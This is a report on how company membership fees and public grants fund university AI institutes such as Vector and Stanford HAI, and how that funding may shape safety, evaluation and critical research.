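# Corporate membership funding of university AI institutes and its effect on research on risk

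## Public grants, company memberships and the research at stake

A membership-funded AI institute is a research organisation funded by both governments and companies. Governments pay a core grant, which covers the institute's general running costs and research rather than a single project. Companies pay a yearly membership fee in return for listed benefits such as early access to results, staff training and a chance to recruit students. Some institutes call this arrangement sponsorship or an affiliates program. The researchers are mostly professors who work for universities and join the institute for its computing, students and contacts.

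The Vector Institute in Toronto, which opened in 2017, is an independent not-for-profit corporation that neither admits students nor grants degrees. It receives federal money through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, as well as a grant from Ontario and contributions from nearly 40 companies. Volunteers from business, government and universities sit on its board. Most of the sponsors listed in Vector's *Annual report 2025-26* are banks, retailers, consultancies and other firms that buy AI, but the top tier also includes Google and NVIDIA, which sell it.

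Vector's 57 faculty members hold posts at universities such as Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia, and 41 of them hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federal award that provides five years of research funding. According to Vector Institute's *Vector Faculty Programs*, faculty members get priority on a computing cluster, help from staff engineers, access to interns and postdocs, and events where they meet companies. Because the professors hold university posts, a sponsor that disliked a professor's work would have little influence over the professor's job, but it could still leave and stop paying its fee.

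A company's payment to an institute can include directed money, whose topic or recipient the company can choose or request, and unrestricted money, which the institute spends as it sees fit. The company steers directed money openly, by agreement, but unrestricted money can shape research only indirectly, through the institute's wish to keep the company as a member.

Other institutes combine public and company funding differently. Mila, in Montréal, has industrial partners including Google, Meta, Anthropic, the Bank of Canada and LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory. Amii, in Edmonton, supplements its federal and Alberta government funding with grants, sponsorships, industry partnerships and fees for services. Since 2020, the US National Science Foundation has funded university-led teams called National AI Research Institutes, sometimes jointly with companies. The UK's Alan Turing Institute,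 which five universities and a research council founded in 2015, has combined public core funding with company partnerships. The government has since pressed it to turn towards defence. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, runs an affiliates program whose top-tier members, according to its *Industry* page, "help shape the problems that keep academic work grounded".

### Origins in the cooperative research centre

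University research centres with company members are older than the present wave of AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, dates its industry–university cooperative research centres to 1973. According to NC State's *Local Evaluation Resources*, an experimental program ran from 1972 to about 1979, and NSF began to build centres systematically in 1980–81.

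In these centres companies and public agencies pay fees into a common pool, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for administration. At least 90% of the members' money goes to the direct costs of shared projects. Members sit on an industry advisory board that ranks and selects the projects. Under NSF rules a full membership normally carries one vote, and an organisation that buys several memberships can cast no more than two. NSF meant its own share to shrink, and its older rules required at least six industrial members, US$300,000 in fees and a plan to manage without the agency. Turkington reported in *Older Centers Aided by NSF Working Well*, published between 1984 and 1990, that NSF had spent US$20 million on the centres since 1978, compared with US$86 million from industry and US$35 million from state governments.

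An early polymer centre at the University of Massachusetts shows in more detail how the steering worked. R. Christopher Knight wrote its case history near the end of its second year, and Eveland, Hetzner and colleagues printed it in *Development of University/Industry Cooperative Research Centers*. Thirteen companies had signed up for three years each. Professors wrote the proposals, the companies rated their interest in each one, and a steering committee of faculty then chose among them. For the second year the committee received 17 proposals and dropped one after the ratings came in. Companies could also read any paper before submission and delay it by up to a year. The professors had worried that companies would treat the fee as a substitute for the unrestricted grants they already gave the department, but private talks produced an informal understanding that they would not. Knight left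 open how far companies should try to influence the direction of fundamental research, and how much guidance academics should accept.

Vector and its sister institutes in Canada kept the recurring fee but use public grants differently. NSF treated its money as a start-up subsidy and let the members choose projects. In Canada, governments remain core funders years after the launch, and federally funded research chairs directly support many of the leading researchers.

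### Safety, evaluation and critical work

Research on the risks of AI falls roughly into three overlapping kinds. Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and robustness (keeping it reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile). Evaluation research measures what AI systems do, through tests, benchmarks and audits. Critical work is research that may count against a product, company or industry, such as studies of bias, harms in use, effects on jobs or market power.

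Companies have commercial reasons to want much safety research. Stanford HAI invites its top-tier members to help shape research problems, including how to make agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, safe at scale. A bank will not give an unreliable agent access to accounts, and a developer will struggle to sell one.

Whether a company welcomes an evaluation depends on who sees the result. MedMe Health, a startup in one of the Vector Institute's programs, worked with the institute to stress-test an AI voice agent that handles pharmacy calls. The company wanted to know whether the agent might accidentally give medical advice or fail to understand some accents, and it fixed the faults before launch. Vector's engineers also built HumaniBench, a benchmark for fairness, empathy and ethical reasoning, and found biases in nearly all leading AI models, particularly over age, race and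 language. A bank choosing a supplier can use that finding, but a company that sells one of the models has less reason to welcome it. Vector still published the finding in its annual report, which is some evidence against suppression, although a result that covers nearly every leading model doesn't single out any sponsor.

One example of critical work would be a study of whether a grocery chain uses personal data to charge shoppers different prices. The public interest in this question is clear from *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), in which the Government of Canada promises stronger privacy law against such "surveillance pricing". But a retailer that sponsors an institute would have little reason to want its fee spent on such a study.

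Published research fits this picture. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, and does less deployment-stage research, the study of AI systems in use, which covers problems such as bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also finds a difference in focus between five AI companies and six US universities. Both papers describe what companies study in their own laboratories, which is a reasonable guide to what they would welcome from an institute but much weaker evidence of what they pay for or discourage there.

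### Agenda effects and outcome effects

Who pays for research can affect which questions researchers study (an agenda effect) and the results or conclusions of a study already under way (an outcome effect). The polymer centre's dropped proposal is a small example of an agenda effect. If a professor had softened a finding to please a member, that would have been an outcome effect.

In practice the two are hard to separate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites evidence that systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. This looks like an outcome effect, but the same work describes another way the pattern can arise. A company can find researchers who already doubt the link and pay them to do more of the work they would have done anyway. The balance of the literature then shifts even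 though every study is honest and no result has changed. Funded researchers publish more and win promotion, so the shift can outlast the grant. The work also describes "distraction science", which is sound and even important research that draws attention to causes of harm other than the company's product.

Membership funding seems more likely to affect an AI institute's research agenda than the results of its papers. One member among forty has little control over any single paper, but every member's renewal matters a little when the institute chooses themes, events and hires. Agenda effects are also harder to detect. Disclosing funding, publishing study plans in advance and having other teams replicate the work can help expose a biased result, but these measures don't reveal studies that nobody proposed.

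### The comparison problem

Whether company membership moves research towards or away from work on risk depends on what the institute would be like without it. The institute might be smaller and funded only by its core grant, or the same size but funded and steered by government alone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an institute has a core grant of C$8 million and spends a quarter of it on safety, evaluation and critical work. Companies then add C$4 million in fees, of which C$0.5 million goes to such work. Spending on this work rises from C$2 million to C$2.5 million, but its share of the combined funding falls from 25% to about 21%.

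| Institute | Budget (C$ million) | Spent on risk work (C$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core grant only | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Core grant plus company fees | 12 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Government replaces the fees, priorities unchanged | 12 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Government replaces the fees and reserves the new money for commercialisation | 12 | 2.0 | 17% |

Compared with the smaller institute, membership has raised the amount of risk research and lowered its share. Compared with the third institute it has lowered both, and compared with the fourth it has raised both. Because the result depends on which institute is used for comparison, a critic and a defender of company funding could agree on every figure and still disagree about the effect.

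Recent Canadian policy makes the fourth row a realistic case. In July 2026 Alberta promised Amii C$50 million over five years, roughly as much as the province had given it in the previous 24 years. *Province's $50M for Amii to spur commercialization, adoption* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that Amii's chief executive tied the money to startups, AI adoption and AI literacy. The federal strategy of June 2026 funds both commercialisation and safety. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists C$130 million for commercialising AI research and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that will use the money to track risks, advance technical research and evaluate models. Researchers from Amii, Mila and Vector already take part in a safety research program that CIFAR's *Impact Report 2024-2025* describes as a government-supported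 initiative. Public funding therefore pays for some safety and evaluation research directly, but it also pushes the institutes towards the commercial uses of AI that their members want.

Public grants and company memberships also affect each other. A government may give a grant because companies have promised to match it, or reduce one because companies are already paying. An institute whose core grant depends on matching funds could lose part of it by refusing membership fees.

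### Why medicine and energy stand in

No study appears to have isolated the effect of membership on what an AI institute investigates. The closest work covers the funding of papers and conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces the funders of individual conference papers, so it may miss membership fees that pay for an institute's computers or events. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies of conference sponsorship came mainly from medicine and public health, and that most were qualitative or looked at particular sponsors.

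Medicine offers the largest body of evidence on company funding. Many trials ask nearly the same question, and journals expect authors to name their funders, so reviewers can sort the trials by sponsor and compare the conclusions. Critics of the technology industry have drawn the harshest parallel with tobacco. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a comparison by Abdalla and Abdalla between Big Tobacco's influence on public health research and Big Tech's on AI research. But medicine is a poor match for an AI institute. A drug company that pays for a trial usually owns the drug, whereas a bank that pays Vector a fee owns few of the systems that Vector's researchers study. Comparing conclusions also mostly reveals how funding affects researchers' findings, rather than which questions they study. Drug regulators require trials before sale, so some awkward questions get studied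 whoever pays, and few rules yet do the same for AI systems in use.

University energy centres that take money from oil and gas companies look more like AI institutes. They sit in or beside universities, may have several corporate funders at once, and publish on subjects that affect the funders' interests. Their funders, however, share an interest in continued demand for fossil fuels, and it is clear in advance which findings would hurt them. Vector's sponsors have divided interests, since a study that embarrasses a model developer may help the bank that buys from it. That division could weaken company influence, but it could also narrow the agenda to subjects that no member objects to. AI companies also lead the research itself. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at 90%. University researchers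 who need those models, or the computing power to build competing ones, may depend on companies in ways that membership fees don't reflect. Findings about energy centres could therefore understate corporate influence on AI research as easily as exaggerate it.

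## What the institutes' accounts show

The Vector Institute publishes audited accounts that separate government funding from company funding. The latest full figures, in its *2024-25 Financials*, cover the year to March 2025, because the annual report for 2025–26 contains no financial statements. In 2024–25, Vector took in C$36.87 million, including C$22.2 million (60%) from governments and C$9.08 million (25%) from industry partners. Most of the rest was investment income and revenue that the accounts label only as "other".

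Some of the public money also has a commercial purpose. The federal government gave C$9.1 million through CIFAR for research and education, including the AI chairs, and C$5 million for commercialisation, which supports programs such as FastLane for startups. Ontario's C$8.1 million covers core programs, scholarships and a health initiative, and most of Ontario's support comes from its ministry for economic development, job creation and trade.

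The accounts for 2023–24, together with the older figures in Vector Institute's *Financial Statements* (2020), show how the balance has shifted.

| Year to March | Total revenue (C$ million) | Governments | Industry partners | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 42% |
| 2020 | 27.4 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 32% |
| 2024 | 35.3 | 20.9 | 9.9 | 28% |
| 2025 | 36.9 | 22.2 | 9.1 | 25% |

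Companies paid slightly more in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, before adjusting for inflation. Their share fell because government grants rose by about 40% over the same period. The earlier drop in their share, from 42% to 32%, came from a fall in company payments, although the timing of payments may account for some of it. Vector counts unrestricted money as revenue when it arrives or falls due, but counts a restricted grant only when it spends the money.

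The 2020 notes list the restricted money that Vector was holding for later years, and all of it came from governments. Under that accounting rule, this suggests Vector treated company payments as unrestricted. Its surplus was C$12.5 million in 2018–19 and C$8.8 million in 2019–20, almost exactly what companies paid in each year. By March 2025 it had net assets of C$48.4 million, more than five years of company payments, so it could risk displeasing a sponsor.

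Vector drew on its reserves in 2024–25, when it spent C$5.9 million more than it took in. Of that gap, C$5.4 million was spending on the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, a federal program to give researchers more computing power. The accounts show no matching income, but the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a federal contribution to Vector for a computing cluster from 2025/26 to 2028/29, so the government may be covering the cost later.

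### What the fees leave over

Vector spends much of its corporate sponsorship money on services for the sponsors. It says the sponsorships support "Industry Innovation programs and related initiatives", and the industry innovation program cost C$5.32 million in 2024–25. If the sponsorship fees pay for the whole program, they leave about C$3.8 million for everything else, or a tenth of Vector's revenue. On the same assumption, they left C$5.1 million, or 14% of revenue, the year before. The amount shrank because fees fell by C$0.8 million and the program's cost rose.

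This is only an estimate, and it varies widely with the assumptions, because Vector doesn't publish which income pays for which program. In its 2020 notes, Vector counts each program's own salaries and supplies, plus a share of the rent, in its cost, and lists general administration separately. Sponsors may also use staff from other programs, such as the AI engineering team, which cost C$5.6 million. But a government grant might cover part of the industry program, in which case more of the fees would be left over.

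| Assumption for 2024–25 | Left over from fees (C$ million) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pay for the industry program | 9.1 | 25% |
| Fees pay for the industry program | 3.8 | 10% |
| Fees also pay a proportional share of administration | 3.0 | 8% |
| Fees pay for the industry program and the AI engineering team | −1.8 | none |

The last row is an extreme case, since the engineering team also works for startups and the public, but it shows that sponsors could cost Vector more than they pay. Vector might still want them, because its public funders want companies to adopt AI. In its 2025–26 annual report, Vector says it trained 5,343 people from industry and provided 94,000 hours of "knowledge transfer" to partner companies. Losing sponsors would weaken that record when a grant came up for renewal, so a sponsor may be worth more to Vector than its net fee.

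### The members and their interests

The top-tier sponsors in 2025–26 are five banks (BMO, CIBC, RBC, Scotiabank and TD), the grocery company Loblaw, the information company Thomson Reuters, Google and NVIDIA. The gold tier has 18 companies, including consultancies, telecoms companies, drug makers and an airline. The silver tier has two sponsors and the bronze tier has 19. Most of the bronze sponsors are young technology companies, including Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models.

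No ordinary member pays enough to have much influence over the budget. Vector Institute's *Ontario strengthens its AI Ecosystem leadership position by extending partnerships* (2022) reports that 24 companies committed about C$40 million over five years. That averages about C$330,000 a year per company, less than 1% of Vector's 2024–25 revenue, although the top tier presumably pays more.

The timing of the companies' funding could matter more than its size. Those 24 agreements run to 2027 and are worth about C$8 million a year, close to all of the industry income. If most of the companies decide at about the same time whether to stay, Vector will have an unusually strong reason to keep its sponsors happy in the months before. Some have decided early, and Telecompaper's *Bell Canada extends enterprise AI partnership with Vector Institute* reports a five-year extension by Bell.

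Some companies have left the Vector Institute. Its *Who we work with* names Shopify as a founding platinum sponsor, but Shopify is missing from the 2025–26 list. So is OMERS, a pension plan that the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* presented as a partner. The three upper tiers shrank from 32 companies to 29 between the two reports. Vector doesn't give reasons, and a company may leave because it has trained enough staff or cut its budget, so the departures are not evidence of a dispute over research.

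Companies that use AI mainly want help choosing and running it. More than 100 OMERS employees attended Vector's sessions. Hitachi Rail's researchers learned to detect faults in sensor data, and Unilever hired an intern who improved its sales forecasts. Accenture's staff worked on monitoring systems and automated evaluation, so testing is part of the help these companies seek.

Companies that sell AI gain from research that makes their products cheaper, more capable or more widely used, and have less to gain from a public ranking that puts a rival first. According to the Vector Institute's *Vector sponsorship from NVIDIA renewed through 2027* (2021), NVIDIA joined projects on scaling up language models and on cutting energy use in data centres, and its chips are used in both.

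The division between companies that use AI and companies that sell it isn't clean. Bell buys AI and also rents out AI infrastructure, while Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers. Users can also be wary of critical studies of their own systems, as a grocery chain would be of a study of its pricing. Five of Vector's top-tier members are banks, so the study to watch for there is one of whether banks' lending systems treat borrowers unfairly.

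### Evaluation and safety work at Vector

Vector's accounts have no line for safety or evaluation research, so they don't show what share of spending goes to it. The projects are public, and Vector's AI engineering team ran the best-known ones. The accounts list this team under "business acceleration" rather than research, which fits the commercial case for testing.

Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation*, published in April 2025, compared 11 language models on 16 benchmarks. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models* that five engineers began the work in summer 2024 to give businesses, researchers and policymakers an independent check on developers' claims. Most of the tests on the institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard* measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The main exceptions are AgentHarm, which measures whether a model acting as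 an agent will carry out harmful requests, and two sets of hacking exercises. None of the leaderboard's tests measures bias.

Vector Institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025) tested 11 models, three of which came from sponsors: Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, and Command R+ from Cohere. It reported that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had better safety profiles than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro because they refused more harmful requests. They also did better on tasks that required a model to act over several steps. Google was a platinum sponsor, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on Vector's sponsor list. This unfavourable safety comparison for a major sponsor's product is the clearest evidence in Vector's public record against an effect of sponsorship on research results, though it is a single case.

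Vector's handling of Cohere is harder to interpret. The article announcing the results doesn't discuss how Command R+ performed, but it includes a "Spotlight on Industry" feature on Cohere's efforts to build better tests for languages other than English. Cohere's work may well deserve the attention, and the evaluation results are publicly available, but a sponsor still received favourable publicity in an article about an evaluation of its own product. Google's role was also mixed, because Vector worked with Google DeepMind to release and validate the laboratory's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

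John Willes, who led the project, told Hemmadi that three evaluators can run the same benchmark and get different results because they set up the tests and models differently. A team that wanted to please a sponsor could make favourable choices in that setup without falsifying anything. Vector limited the risk by publishing its code, the questions and the models' answers, so that outsiders can repeat the tests. Publishing these helps less with the choice of tests, which is where an agenda effect would appear.

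Vector said it couldn't keep testing every new model and hoped other organisations would take over some of the work. Its study of 11 models appears in both the 2024–25 and 2025–26 annual reports, so adding up the projects in the two reports would overstate how much evaluation Vector does.

*HumaniBench* (Raza, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that handle both images and text on qualities such as fairness, empathy and robustness. It used about 32,000 pairs of images and questions built from news photographs, with experts checking the answers, and asked some of the questions in 11 languages. It measured fairness by comparing a model's accuracy across groups by age, gender, race, occupation and sport. Every model had gaps in fairness and did less well in some languages. The two proprietary models led on ethics, reasoning and empathy, while the 13 open-source models were better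 at linking words to parts of an image and handling damaged images.

Seven of the nine authors worked at Vector, so this was the institute's own research rather than a professor's project that carried its name. The main findings compare open-source with proprietary models rather than one developer with another. *HumaniBench* can show that a model describes one group less accurately than another under test conditions, but it can't show what happens when a shop or an employer uses that model.

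Vector's health projects come closer to studying AI in use. Its toolkit for hospitals includes CyclOps, software that checks whether an AI system is fair and detects when the system's incoming data has drifted from what the system was built for. Most of the hospitals that would use it are not on the sponsor list, and Ontario pays for a separate health initiative. If research on deployed AI turns out to be stronger in health than in banking or retail, possible reasons include the source of the money, better data and stricter rules in medicine.

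The safety program with the clearest public funding is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR, which runs outside Vector. Nine of the 1,488 researchers in Vector's community joined it: three faculty members, two affiliated professors and four postdoctoral fellows. Nicolas Papernot, another Vector faculty member, co-directs the program. Professors can work on safety without joining, so these numbers are a poor measure of how much safety research goes on at Vector. But part of this work has its own public funder and could continue if every sponsor left.

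Company fees may still help safety research indirectly. All four postdocs hold fellowships from Vector, whose budget combines company fees with other money and pays for shared staff and events. The accounts don't show how each company's fee was spent, so a fee could support a safety researcher even if no company asked for that.

### Company influence outside the fee line

Providing a quarter of revenue doesn't give companies a quarter of the influence. A small payment can matter a great deal if the institute would have to close a program without it, and a large one may matter little if the institute has long contracts and reserves. The revenue share also leaves out personal ties to companies. Ed Clark, who chairs Vector's board, used to run TD Bank, and another board member, Michael Serbinis, founded League, a bronze sponsor. Sanja Fidler, a Vector co-founder and faculty member, is also a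 vice president of AI research at NVIDIA. These ties may bring useful knowledge as well as pressure, and they would remain if the companies stopped paying fees.

Companies also give money and equipment directly to researchers. Vector's 2025–26 report lists awards from Google, NVIDIA and Amazon to Xiaoxiao Li, who holds a federal research chair in responsible AI. Such awards go to the professor and don't have to pass through the institute's accounts, but they may affect a laboratory's choice of project more than a sponsor's fee does.

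Access to models is another form of support. In July 2026 Anthropic committed C$10 million to research on "beneficial and responsible applications of AI" in Canada. According to *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* (2026), the partners include Vector, Mila, Amii, universities and two health organisations. The support includes credits for using Claude. Anthropic had not published how the support was split among the partners. Vector could gain from a developer not on its list of sponsors. Free credits make it easier to study Claude, including its faults, but they also encourage researchers to build their work around one company's product.

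### Mila, Amii and the American institutes

Public figures for the other institutes allow only a partial comparison. Alberta's new C$50 million for Amii works out at C$10 million a year, more than Ontario gave Vector in 2024–25. Amii's income from companies combines sponsorships with fees for specific services, which are different from membership payments, so counting the total as membership income would overstate it. Mila names its industrial partners, but the list doesn't show how much each one pays.

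All three Canadian institutes will share in new federal money. McLauchlan reports that the government pledged about 70 more AI chairs, which should raise the public share of research funding. The institutes are also linked to the Venture Scientist Fund, which has a target of raising US$100 million for at least 55 startups from them. A professor with a stake in a startup has a commercial interest that does not appear in membership figures.

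Companies fund the US National AI Research Institutes differently, by joining NSF in paying for a round of awards or a theme. NSF runs the competition, and a typical institute receives about US$20 million over five years. In 2020 Google promised US$5 million, about a quarter of a typical award, towards an institute on interaction between people and AI. Accenture, Amazon, Google and Intel contributed to the 2021 round, which provided US$220 million for 11 institutes. Capital One, a bank, joined Intel as a partner in a US$100 million round in 2025.

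Google's quarter and the industry share at Vector are only superficially similar. Google openly chose a subject to fund, once, before any research team had won the award. Vector's sponsors pay an existing institute with many subjects and can reconsider every few years, which gives the institute a continuing reason to think about what they want.

Stanford HAI is the hardest to compare because its finances are part of the whole university's. Comparing its affiliates' total fees with Vector's 25% would also require the institute's full budget, including gifts and research grants.

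## What a membership fee buys

An institute's accounts record how much companies pay but not what they get for it, so the best public evidence of the benefits is the price lists, brochures and policies that universities publish to attract members. UIDP's *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* (2017), a handbook for universities and companies, describes two common designs. In relationship-focused programs, members mostly attend events and meet researchers. In research-focused programs, most of the fees go into a shared pool for research, and a board of industry members often advises on projects. AI institutes tend to mix the two, offering members some combination of recruits, early access to results, places for visiting staff, a say in research topics and a better reputation.

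### Recruits, early results, visitors and reputation

Recruitment is usually the cheapest of these benefits. CSAIL, the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), charges US$30,000 a year for its student engagement membership. MIT CSAIL's *Alliance Benefits* (2025) lists a book of student résumés and two recruiting talks a year as part of that membership. Stanford's Center for AI Safety offers recruiting benefits only to companies that pay at least US$150,000. The Vector Institute groups sponsors into tiers at its career fair, where more than 500 master's students look for work. Each platinum sponsor may bring up to 12 people. These benefits don't give companies a formal say over research, although students may drift towards subjects in which members are hiring.

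Stanford HAI offers its top-tier members "early visibility into results", but university rules require its programs to share results with members and the public alike. The benefit is therefore smaller than it sounds, and the head start comes from conversations and seminars about unfinished work. This can still matter for evaluation research, because a company that hears early about a fault in its product can fix it before publication or prepare a rebuttal.

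Visiting staff cost extra. CSAIL charges US$90,000 a year to host a company's researcher, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program* lists the same benefit at US$75,000 on top of the fee. Stanford University's *Guidelines* let these visitors work with professors in the program's general area but bar them from pursuing a project with a defined scope or deliverables for their employer. HAI also lets a company expert mentor a PhD student under a professor's guidance. Mentoring probably shapes research more than a seminar does, because the mentor can influence a thesis from the start.

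Companies also pay to be associated with an institute. The Stanford Center for AI Safety displays the logos of members at every tier, starting at US$50,000. In its *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies, the center promises that membership "signals your organization's commitment to responsible AI to regulators, customers, and the public". The published terms don't require members to meet any safety standard. Stanford also expects its programs to admit all companies willing to meet the obligations of membership, within limits of size and focus. That rule prevents favouritism, but it also makes a logo on the center's website weak evidence of how safely a company behaves.

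### The share a company can direct

Members' say over research topics affects the research agenda most directly, and three Stanford programs handle it differently. The Stanford AI Lab gives members the least say. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates*, members pay US$250,000 a year in unrestricted money. A member that pays more may ask the lab to spend the extra on a particular research area or a named professor, but the program's director decides. The lab also offers a "token" for further engagement at US$85,000 a year. If the token counts as directed money, a member that buys one can direct about a quarter of its total payment.

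The Center for AI Safety sells involvement in research themes. Supporters pay US$50,000 and get no theme, associates pay US$150,000 for one, and strategic members pay US$300,000 for two and can also support a named scholar or project. The center doesn't assign a sum to each theme, so the share of fees that members direct can't be calculated. As at the AI Lab, a member may request a topic or professor for additional money, and the director decides.

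Part of each large membership fee at Stanford HAI goes into what the institute calls a "wallet", which the member can spend on research that matches its priorities, on mentoring a PhD student or on sending a visiting scholar. Stanford HAI's brochure *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* (2022) offered a US$400,000 wallet for a US$1 million fee. Members could use it to buy research tokens for projects that fitted their "priorities and corporate agendas". Stanford HAI's *HAI Industrial Affiliates Program* (2025) offered a US$550,000 wallet for the same fee. HAI's current price list keeps that offer and adds a US$350,000 tier with a US$200,000 wallet, which supports broader research themes. A US$75,000 tier has no wallet.

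The share for HAI's founding members, who include Google, is harder to work out. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* lists a yearly wallet of US$1.155 million, a "$5M annual membership" and a duration of three years. If the US$5 million is a yearly fee, as the wording suggests, a founding member pays US$15 million over three years and directs 23% of it. If it covers all three years, the yearly fee is about US$1.67 million and the member directs 69% of it. The second reading fits HAI's other prices better, because under the first a founding member would pay five times the affiliate fee for about twice the wallet. But founding members may have meant part of their payment as a gift, which would explain the difference.

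| Program | Yearly fee (US$) | Directed money (US$) | Directed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab, basic membership | 250,000 | 0 | 0% |
| AI Lab, with one token | 335,000 | 85,000 | 25% |
| HAI affiliate, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 40% |
| HAI top tier, 2025 and now | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 55% |
| HAI middle tier, now | 350,000 | 200,000 | 57% |
| HAI founding member, US$5 million a year | 5,000,000 | 1,155,000 | 23% |
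| HAI founding member, US$5 million over three years | 1,667,000 | 1,155,000 | 69% |

Between 2022 and 2025, HAI's unrestricted income from each US$1 million member fell from US$600,000 to US$450,000. The drop may have been smaller, because the 2022 offer also included a first-year membership of the AI Lab with one token. If that token came on top of the wallet, HAI's unrestricted income in 2022 was nearer 49% of the fee.

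Members sometimes direct their money to research on risk. When Accenture joined in 2022, it planned to support faculty research on AI safety and trust, according to Stanford HAI's *Accenture Advances AI Research* (2022). The accounting and consulting firm PwC chose the explainability and accountability of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. It also chose the economic and workforce effects of AI. Both firms advise clients on adopting AI, so they gain when clients have reason to trust it. Their choices are evidence that directed money can pay for safety research. They are weaker evidence that it can pay for critical work, because a study of workforce effects could document lost jobs or help employers reorganise their offices.

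In the academic year 2021–22, HAI's founding members program distributed almost US$1.5 million to faculty and programs across Stanford, according to Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023). The projects covered foundation models, trust in AI, social computing, conversational AI and human interaction with computers and robots. Only trust in AI is plainly research on risk, and HAI didn't publish how much each subject received. The total was equal to about a tenth of the US$14 million that HAI spent on research that year, so members directed a small part of its research agenda, even if they had a large say in how their own fees were spent.

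That same year, HAI ran a competition for tools that check whether AI systems already in use are biased or cause other harm. The Rockefeller Foundation provided the US$71,000 in prizes. This is only one case, but here a charitable foundation paid for the kind of research on deployed systems that companies have least reason to request.

### Stanford's rules on results, ownership and control

All three programs operate under rules that Stanford first issued in 1982. The current version, *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019), requires programs to share their results openly and promptly with members and the public, so a member can't pay to keep a finding private or block a paper. Members get no special rights to intellectual property. Companies may suggest research, but the faculty choose the topics and the participants. The university does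 not commit to producing particular reports or following a work plan.

A company that wants more than these membership rules allow can sign a sponsored research agreement, in which it funds one laboratory to carry out an agreed plan. According to Stanford University's *For Companies*, the sponsor typically gets the first right to license any resulting inventions or software. A company may well meet a professor through its membership and later sign such an agreement with them. Its part in that professor's research would then be larger than its membership fee suggests.

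HAI's wallet may conflict with the university's guidelines, under which programs pool their income and a single company may not direct it to a particular professor. A program may still use membership fees to support one researcher's laboratory if it attaches no statement of work or deliverables. HAI's 2025 brochure describes a yearly cycle that starts with the member's AI priorities. Members and faculty then agree on project scopes and "metrics for success", hold check-ins during the year and finally discuss whether to renew the project. The cycle could comply with the rules if the professors write the proposals, the director approves them and the metrics are not binding. Even without formal deliverables, a professor whose funding is discussed every year has a reason to please the company.

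Stanford requires each program to publish its fees, benefits, research activities and current members on a website. Programs must also tell the university their total income and identify any participating professor who consults for a member, sits on its advisory board or owns its shares, but the website rule doesn't cover this information. An outsider can therefore see which companies belong to a program but may not learn how much it collects or which of its professors have private ties to its members.

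The rules protect research results from members' influence better than they protect the choice of topics. At Stanford, a company has no contractual means of stopping a result it dislikes. But professors can still take up a member's suggestion, and those who choose their own topics may lack the money to study them.

### Votes and publication delays elsewhere

Members of the US cooperative research centres vote on projects, which gives them more formal power over the agenda than Stanford's affiliates have. Companies that buy a partial membership typically get a partial vote in proportion to their fee. However, under the National Science Foundation's *Membership Agreement*, the members' advisory board mainly makes recommendations on projects and bylaws, which suggests that the universities formally make the final decisions. Neither the companies nor the universities can renegotiate the agreement.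 The NSF still runs the program, but in 2026 it was not accepting proposals for new centres until it issued new rules.

Voting by members favours some kinds of risk research over others. If a centre's members are all companies that build AI agents, a project on better ways to test agents could attract votes from all of them. A public comparison of their products might pass if enough members expected to do well, but a study of harms common to the whole industry would have no obvious supporter on the board. Government agencies can also join and vote, which could give such a study a sponsor.

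Members can also read any paper before it appears and ask in writing for a delay, giving reasons. Each centre sets its own maximum delay, and NSF (2020) gives 90 days as typical. An older *Sample Agreement Form* allowed up to a year, as did the polymer centre. The delay normally leaves time to file for a patent, and the agreement reserves the researchers' right to publish afterwards. For safety findings, even a short delay could matter, because a fault in a widely used AI system can harm people in the meantime.

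The universities own a cooperative centre's inventions. Members get a royalty-free licence if they pay the patent costs. If only one company wants a licence, it may obtain an exclusive one for a fee. A centre can release its software as open source or put its work in the public domain, but members still have the right to review papers before publication.

Corporate partners of CSAIL pay US$90,000 a year and can attend the meetings of one research initiative, but can't vote on which projects it funds. Initiative members pay between US$180,000 and US$250,000 a year for a seat and a vote on one initiative's board, along with closer access to the laboratory. Joining all three initiatives costs US$450,000 a year.

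Berkeley's AI research laboratory set up a similar arrangement with Amazon, Facebook, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing. Facebook AI (2019) announced it as the BAIR Open Research Commons. According to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, Wave joined other companies on an advisory board, and the program aimed to share its research with AI researchers worldwide as well as with members.

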